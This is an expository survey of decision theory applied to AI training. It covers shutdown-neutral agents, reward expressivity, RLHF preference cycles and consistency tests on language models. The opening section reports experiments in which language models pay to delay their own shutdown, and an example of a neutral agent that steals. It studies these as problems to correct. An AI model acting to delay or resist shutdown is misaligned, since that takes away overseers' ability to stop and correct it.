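### Training for neutrality

Developers can't train an agent to choose at random just by rewarding the best action, because one fixed action will always do at least as well. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, therefore put an agent through the same small game many times and reduce its reward for repeating a length of life. On run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

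λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best it can do is choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible whichever it chooses. They found that simple agents learned to do this in a single game.

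Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks to collect coins on small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. On 200 grids the networks had not seen, their choices between lengths scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing both equally often), where a 79–21 split scores about 0.75. The networks collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they chose, 11% to 18% more than networks trained in the ordinary way. The experimenters had not expected this advantage, and suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from relying too much on details of the training grids.

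A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two small language models and a more direct test of neutrality. In each of 500 written scenarios, a model could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. Paying raised its expected score but lowered its score for each possible shutdown time, so a neutral agent would never pay:

| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After | Scenarios where paying was the likeliest choice, before training | After |
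|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so some of what they learned carried over to gambles. But a model that acted on these probabilities would still give something up to delay shutdown about a quarter of the time, and the proof that neutral agents allow shutdown requires that they never do this. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown in scenarios where delaying would have improved its score for every shutdown time. It may have learned to avoid delaying shutdown in general instead of learning to be neutral.

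Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this training makes agents much less useful. On one of his grids, an agent has two steps before shutdown, or five if it presses the button, and it needs the extra steps to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral one presses it only half the time. Adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer life can make the loss arbitrarily large. The usefulness score does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with others whose lives have the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins collected would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness.

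Thornley's theory answers part of this. When an agent is uncertain about when shutdown will come, it doesn't choose at random between a short life and a long one, and it can still make long-term investments. But it ignores how its actions affect how long it will keep running, and this can be expensive. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 later if nobody shuts it down first. Stealing cuts its chance of reaching the $100 from 99% to 1%. A neutral agent that cares only about the user's money steals anyway, because stealing earns a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. The user can then expect about $3 instead of $100. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing.

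Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept such losses. If an agent cares about what people want, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, which gives the agent a reason to stop. He thinks nobody has yet shown that advanced agents would ignore such a request when a catastrophe was at stake. Thornley designed his proposal for agents that don't care what people want, so he and Thorstad disagree largely about how likely developers are to build such agents.

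## The axioms built into reward maximisation and learning from human comparisons

Money-pump arguments are about what an advanced agent might become, but developers who train an agent by *reinforcement learning* build in most of the axioms from the start. After each step the agent receives a number, its *reward*, and training adjusts the agent to maximise the average total. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards.

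### Which preferences a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions someone's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The preferences are over *histories*, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. If they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives every history a utility. A developer could then reward each step by however much it raises that utility. But this reward might depend on everything that had happened so far, whereas the standard choice, a *Markov* reward, depends only on the latest step.

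A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may only multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. For example, suppose γ(t) is 1 and a coin toss decides whether someone gets a holiday or a dull weekend. The person must then not care whether an hour's wait comes before the holiday or before the weekend.

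Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if they follow the expected value of a utility u for which

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r is a Markov reward, t is any step and h is any history.

Some sensible preferences fail the fifth condition. Suppose a robot cook makes fish or soup for lunch and again for dinner, and its owner wants the two meals to be different. A soup dinner then has to earn more than a fish dinner after a fish lunch, but less after a soup lunch. No pair of rewards does both, and γ can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. The example simplifies one from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which first proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. The owner's preference violates none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the developer can fix the problem by letting the reward depend on a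 record of what the robot served for lunch. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes more recent work along these lines, which makes it possible to express goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Other goals violate the axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on the average of some quantity can break independence. Suppose a courier robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels for 10 units and plan B delivers 8 for 12, so the designer prefers A. If the robot instead goes out only when a coin lands heads, A averages 2.5 parcels for 5 units and B averages 4 for 6. Both are within the limit, so the designer prefers B. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) found that Markov rewards can't express most goals that combine several objectives or depend on risk.

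A designer who gives up only the continuity axiom can replace the single reward with an ordered list of rewards, in which a later entry matters only when the earlier ones tie. An agent that puts shutdown instructions ahead of everything else has preferences like this. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identified a condition under which a single reward can't represent an agent's preferences. They also found that the best policies for such lists keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies for a single reward.

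### Learning the reward from comparisons

It is hard to write down a reward for good answers to arbitrary questions. Developers of language models therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

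This is the logit form of Luce's rule. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Like Luce's rule in general, the formula implies strong stochastic transitivity. If r(A) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(C), the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so the probability of choosing A over C is at least as high as that of choosing A over B or B over C. The other two probabilities determine it exactly, because the odds multiply. If people choose A over B 60% of the time (3 to 2) and B over C 80% of the time (4 to 1), the formula implies that they choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

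Suppose that three equal groups of people hold the three rankings from the earlier example of random choice, so that two-thirds majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The best-fitting scores are the ones that correctly predict how many comparisons each answer wins in total. If people compare every pair equally often, each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which is half overall. Equal scores predict this result, so the fitted model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, which removes the cycle.

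More data would not recover what was lost. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that fitting the formula finds the probabilities closest to the true ones among those that scores can produce, so it recovers the true probabilities only if some set of scores can produce them. A different formula would not help either. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the same three groups as an example and show that scores can agree with every majority only if the majorities contain no cycle.

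A small difference in group sizes can break the tie. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, x scores slightly higher than y and z. Without the penalty for drifting, a language model trained on these scores would always answer x, although 66% of people prefer z to x. The scores also depend on which comparisons the developers collect. With equal groups, if people compare x with y twice as often as the other pairs, x again scores highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

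The formula can also fail to rank the majority's favourite first when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Across all the pairwise comparisons, red wins seven times, blue six and green two. Three of the five people like blue best, but the fitted model puts red first because it ranks options by total wins.

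It is less clear how often majorities form cycles in practice. Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three people rank the answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, and an answer that beats every other by a majority becomes unlikely. Their theorem allows some answers to be more popular than others, but only within a fixed ratio. Real answers may not meet this condition, because they include nonsense that everyone ranks last.

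There is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in two widely used collections of human ratings, the typical rater, not just a careless few, treated similar prompts inconsistently. Some developers clean up their data before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its developers corrected comparisons that created cycles conflicting with a trusted reward model, or gave them less weight. This may remove mistakes, but it would also remove any real cycles in people's preferences.

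Comparisons of two answers can't distinguish a divided population from an indecisive one. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers from best to worst as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. They produce the same data as a population in which each person has a two-in-three chance of picking x over y, y over z, and z over x. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers need rankings of at least three answers to tell different types of people apart.

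### Learning without transitivity

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy π (a rule giving the probability of each answer) that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

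For the three equal groups, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. Against x, this policy ties when it answers x, loses two thirds of the time when it answers y, and wins two thirds of the time when it answers z, so it wins half the time overall. Always answering x would lose to z two times in three. The solution changes smoothly with the group sizes. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, it gives x 34% of the time, y 32% and z 34%.

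Liu and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, the solution mixes answers exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority. Mixing therefore protects a minority only when there is no overall winner, although they present it as a way to preserve minority views. In the colour example, the policy always answers blue, which two of the five people like least.

The policy can also violate regularity. With only x and y available, it always answers x, but adding z raises the probability of y from zero to a third. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out a related weakness, that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the probabilities, however close the copy is.

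A preference model that reads answers in pairs needs about K² comparisons to judge K answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version each answer is an arrow (a, b) on a flat surface, and the score of the first answer against the second is

s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, as in the general form of regret theory. The probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If every arrow has the same b, the formula reduces to Bradley and Terry's. For the three equal groups, arrows about 0.89 long and 120 degrees apart give s = 0.69 and reproduce every two-thirds majority exactly.

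Zhang and colleagues' model correctly predicted every preference in cycles they built from existing ratings, while Bradley–Terry models correctly predicted 50% to 63%. Language models trained with the new scores won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo than the Bradley–Terry versions in all 12 reported settings, but their answers were longer. After an adjustment for length, the Bradley–Terry versions did better in 10 of the 12.

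Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a gap in the arrow model. Suppose a fourth answer beats x, y and z. Its arrow would need all three of the others within the half-turn on one side of it, but arrows that form a cycle point all the way round. Longer lists of numbers solve the problem for this cycle, though no fixed length works for every cycle. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

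s = r(A) − r(B) + (a cyclic part).

With a high enough r, one answer can beat every answer in a cycle. On a standard test of reward models, the model improved modestly on the Bradley–Terry and arrow models, by 1.23% in the highlighted example. Language models trained with it also did better after the adjustment for length.

Dropping transitivity makes preferences harder to estimate from limited data. A single score for x draws on every comparison that involves x, while an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two approaches when people's preferences do fit a single score. With K answers and the same amount of data, the upper bound on error is about √K times larger for the unrestricted model, or 10 times larger for 100 answers. Such errors can lead a language model in training towards answers that the preference model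 wrongly favours. Since these are upper bounds, the actual errors may differ by less.

### Borrowing from prospect theory

Another group of methods uses the shape of prospect theory's value function. *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs no comparisons, only labels marking single answers as good or bad. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an answer, and let z be a reference point shared by all the answers. As *SLIME* (2026) sets out the method, training tries to reduce

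- λ₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a good answer
- λ₂ × σ(β(r − z)) for a bad one,

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With β = 1, making a good answer more likely has less than a fifth as much effect at 3 units above the reference point as it has at the reference point. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let developers make bad answers count for more, like losses in prospect theory.

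In *KTO*'s experiments, the method did at least as well as methods that use comparisons. *Humanline* (2025) adds a version of prospect theory's probability weighting and reports a proof that the most common training objectives already contain a value function of this kind.

None of this makes the trained model choose among gambles as people do, because the curve applies to how likely the model is to give an answer. The method doesn't recover cycles in majority preference either. If each of the three equal groups marks only its favourite answer as good, each answer is marked good a third of the time, and nobody can tell from the labels which answer in each pair the majority prefers.

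### Inferring goals from inconsistent choices

All these methods treat people's judgements as evidence of what they want. Bowling and colleagues note that inconsistent behaviour doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. An AI system that learns from behaviour therefore has to work out which choices reflect the goal and which are errors.

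Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Someone who takes gamble C, a certain £4, over gamble A may want money and dislike risk. They may also want nothing and act from habit, or want to be poor and be very bad at pursuing that goal.

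Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. "The person wants to do exactly what they do" takes hardly more words than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe the person's goals and biases separately. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives the opposite goal and adds almost no length.

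An observer therefore needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A student in Tversky's experiment applied one when he saw that his choices were cyclic and decided that he must have made a mistake.

Researchers usually assume that people choose the best option, or that they follow something like the logit rule. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that very small errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

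In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio experiment, 80% of people chose 3,000 over a riskier 4,000 when the 3,000 was certain, but only 35% did when both probabilities were cut to a quarter. An expected-utility model with logit errors, fitted to these figures, predicts 75% and 57%. An AI assistant relying on that model would choose the chance of 3,000 for people in the second case, although most of them wanted the chance of 4,000.

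*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people to compare the harm from people's biases with the harm from ignoring those biases. In one case, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. An AI system that assumes the logit rule concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. Across the simulations, wrongly assuming the logit rule did far more damage than the biases did. When the AI system knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made their goals easier to infer.

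## Testing language models for consistent preferences

A developer can train a language model towards a single consistent score and still get a model that chooses inconsistently. Researchers test for this by giving models the kinds of questions that psychologists give people. A model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of its earlier answers, which no human subject can do.

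### How a test works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models with 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two events, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". The experimenters usually asked each question ten times, asked it again with the events swapped, and recorded how often the model picked each event.

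They then checked sets of three events for preference cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

They also fitted a utility function to the choices. In their formula, the probability of choosing x over y is

p(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where μ(x) is the average utility of event x, σ(x) is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. With 500 events, the formula has 1,000 adjustable numbers and could easily fit noise. The fairer test is therefore whether it predicts *held-out* choices, which played no part in the fitting. Larger models were more predictable. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the outcomes, as expected utility requires. The utilities of GPT-4o stayed highly correlated when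 Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

### Position bias and forced answers

Many language models favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Suppose a model always takes whichever gamble comes first. If the experimenter lists the pairs as A and B, A and C, and B and C, the model's choices fit the ranking A, B, C. Reversing every pair gives the ranking C, B, A. If the pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and A, the model chooses in a cycle. If the experimenter averages over both orders, the model picks each gamble half the time and looks indifferent.

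Averaging a model's choices over both presentation orders can make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model favours A over B by odds of 3 to 1, but coming first multiplies an option's odds by 9. It picks A 96% of the time when A comes first and 25% when B does. The average is 61%, but without the bias it would be 75%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) corrects for this by working with the odds. The geometric mean of 27 to 1 and 1 to 3 is 3 to 1, which recovers the original preference if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

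To measure position bias by itself, Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models a choice between two identical investment portfolios. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, nearly always chose the same letter. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and a model that has to answer may be expressing indifference, as a person might by always saying "A". The bias is more serious if it changes choices between different options.

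Forcing a model to answer also hides cases where it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses. Buchanan and Foster measure it by how likely the model is to give one of the permitted letters. For Llama 3.1 (70B), that probability was only about 76%. Neither measure can distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, which would require something like the bruised-apple test.

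### Does one ranking describe a model?

Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to calculate how a model trades one good against another. They report that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they asked the model about states of the world, and good news can imply bad news. For example, if doctors save someone in Norway from cholera, then there is cholera in Norway. This objection is weaker for terminal illness, which exists everywhere, but it shows that a consistent utility may not measure what the experimenter intended.

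Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single ranking is enough to predict a language model's preferences. They tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, people in driverless-car dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Some of GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

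All seven models violated strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the choice between the best and worst of three options to be at least as predictable as either of the other two pairwise choices. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. They conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can explain the choices.

That conclusion is too strong, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail when the utilities of some options vary more than those of others. Suppose three events have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Under Mazeika and colleagues' formula, a model chooses the first over the second 92% of the time and the second over the third 63% of the time, but the first over the third only 74% of the time. A single ranking can explain all three figures, though not a reliable cycle like GPT-OSS's.

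Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. This often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, though a single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the driving dilemmas but about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three even for city populations, where there is a correct answer. The extra rankings therefore can't all represent competing values, and some may come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

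### Choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to choose immediately, without reasoning first. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. After correcting for position bias, Buchanan and Foster found few cycles, but the models did much worse on another condition:

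| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
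| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

A score of 1 is perfect in every column. For transitivity, the score is the share of cases in which a model that chose X over Y and Y over Z also chose X over Z, so random answers would score 0.5.

The last column tests the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the property of Luce's rule that caused the problem with the red and blue buses. It requires that adding a third option not change the odds between the first two. The condition is more reasonable here, because Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. If a model always ranks it last, its presence shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. But a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor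 of three, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

The extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured an option, and seldom which option it favoured. Buchanan and Foster suspect that position bias is the cause and say the two scores are strongly correlated, but the correlation in the table is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has extreme position bias but one of the better scores for irrelevant alternatives, while Gemma 2 shows the reverse.

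Models with consistent preferences can still give conflicting advice. All twelve models were risk-averse, but Ministral 3 was nearly four times as risk-averse as Qwen 3 (8B), by the fitted estimates. Given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, Ministral should take the safer portfolio and Qwen the riskier one. Buchanan and Foster were also able to train Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen attitude to risk.

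### Ranking moral wrongs

Moral choices were less stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off. The wrongs violated seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care for others, and came in six sets at different levels of severity. Each model saw every pair in a set in both orders, which gave 60 groups of 21 choices.

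A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word or symbol. Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need to estimate them from repeated answers. They found that:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with every majority choice.
- In eight sets, the model also followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.
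- In 13 sets, some mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities exactly.

The 36 sets are better evidence of structure than they may seem, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the 21 choices would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But a model that always picked the first option could produce one every time if the principles stayed in a fixed order. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care fell from the most important principle to the second least important.

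Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did. This can happen when sets fail in opposite directions. If the three probabilities in the triangle inequality add up to 2.1 in one set and 0.9 in another, both sets fail, but their average of 1.5 passes. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, so their cycle counts may also miss some inconsistency.

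### Reasoning before answering

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models that reason in writing before they answer with models that answer immediately. Their models included Qwen3 (4B and 8B), Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 (7B). They tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as follows:

- **Completeness:** does the model make the same choice when the options are swapped?
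- **Transitivity:** do its choices among three options avoid cycles?
- **Continuity:** as the chance of $30 instead of $10 rises from 0% to 100%, does the model switch just once from a certain $20 to the gamble?
- **Independence:** does its preference survive when the experimenter mixes both options with the same third gamble?

Reasoning models satisfied the axioms more often. Tak and colleagues argue that economists shouldn't treat models that don't reason as decision-makers with stable preferences, because these models often fail even basic requirements. Their findings don't necessarily conflict with Buchanan and Foster's, since Tak and colleagues count a choice that depends on order as a violation, while Buchanan and Foster remove the effect of order before testing transitivity.

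The tests of continuity and independence are fairly easy. Their prompts include an instruction to maximise money, so the tests partly measure whether the model can follow it. In the published independence example, one option pays $30 with probability 67% and the other pays $20 with the same probability, and both otherwise pay $10. The first option dominates the second, so a person who made Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices would pass this test easily.

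With reasoning on, Qwen3 (4B) usually chose the option with the higher expected value even when nobody had told it to. It showed little sign of the distorted probabilities or the aversion to losses that prospect theory describes. But it differed from people in other ways:

- People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay for it. All the models Tak and colleagues tested did the opposite.
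- People often prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. Most of the models did so almost every time. Olmo 3 without reasoning appeared not to care, but only because it was largely following the order of the options.
- People want more compensation for a longer wait. Qwen3 (4B) wanted less, although the larger 8B version behaved normally.

When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 (4B) to act afraid, it stopped gambling altogether. Emotional instructions like this also slightly lowered its compliance with the axioms.

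### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

A model with a consistent ranking may still not act on it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are still stated preferences, so they do not show how the models would act.

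In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model first chose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Three of the four lists of outcomes varied the number of lives saved, which probably made many comparisons easy, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of held-out choices between policies.

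Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked highly and another for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes, reading each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Zhou and Ackerman compared 8,400 pairs this way.

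They also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice:

| Prompt for one entry | Prompt for the other | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

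The promised outcomes had no detectable effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Urging them to try harder improved performance in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they weren't already doing their best.

A model might have ignored the sponsor because it didn't believe the money was real. The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, which is evidence against this, but developers may have trained the models to avoid helping with such causes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do. So the competition shows that a consistent ranking doesn't always motivate a model, though it may still affect what the model does in other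 cases.

Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost. The models in all these studies are older or smaller than the best available in December 2026. Some theorists who expect capable agents to become coherent would predict fewer cycles in newer models, and Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest the same. But fewer cycles wouldn't necessarily mean stronger motives.

### Coherent or like people?

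Some uses of a language model call for coherent choices, and others for choices that resemble people's. Tak and colleagues recommend balancing these two aims according to how people will use the model.

A company that uses a model to predict how customers will react to a new product needs the model to choose as they do. If a decoy makes customers switch brands, the simulated customers should switch too. The simulation should also reproduce the differences between customers, since one that gives everyone the same ranking can still match the average. It may also need to reproduce inconsistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to do. This helps when the model simulates customers, but a model giving financial advice could recommend a savings plan and later recommend that the client abandon it.

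A model that makes purchases, allocates hospital beds or advises a court should give the same answer when someone reorders the options or adds an irrelevant one. It also needs the right preferences, which a test of coherence can't establish. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then infer how much weight on each kind of error would best explain the choice. If a model sends too many patients home, this could help a hospital tell whether the model underestimates the chance of illness or gives too little weight to missing a case.

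A consistent system can use different rankings for different users. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a system serving people with different moral views might reasonably draw on several rankings, while one that follows a strict protocol should apply a single ranking firmly. A personal assistant may need both a realistic model of its user's inconsistent choices, to work out what the user wants, and a coherent procedure for acting on it.

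The models that set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it fail both standards, because they don't resemble people and would be easy to exploit. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it for $10, a dealer could buy the mug and sell it back at a profit of $2. People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay for it, which protects them from this trade.
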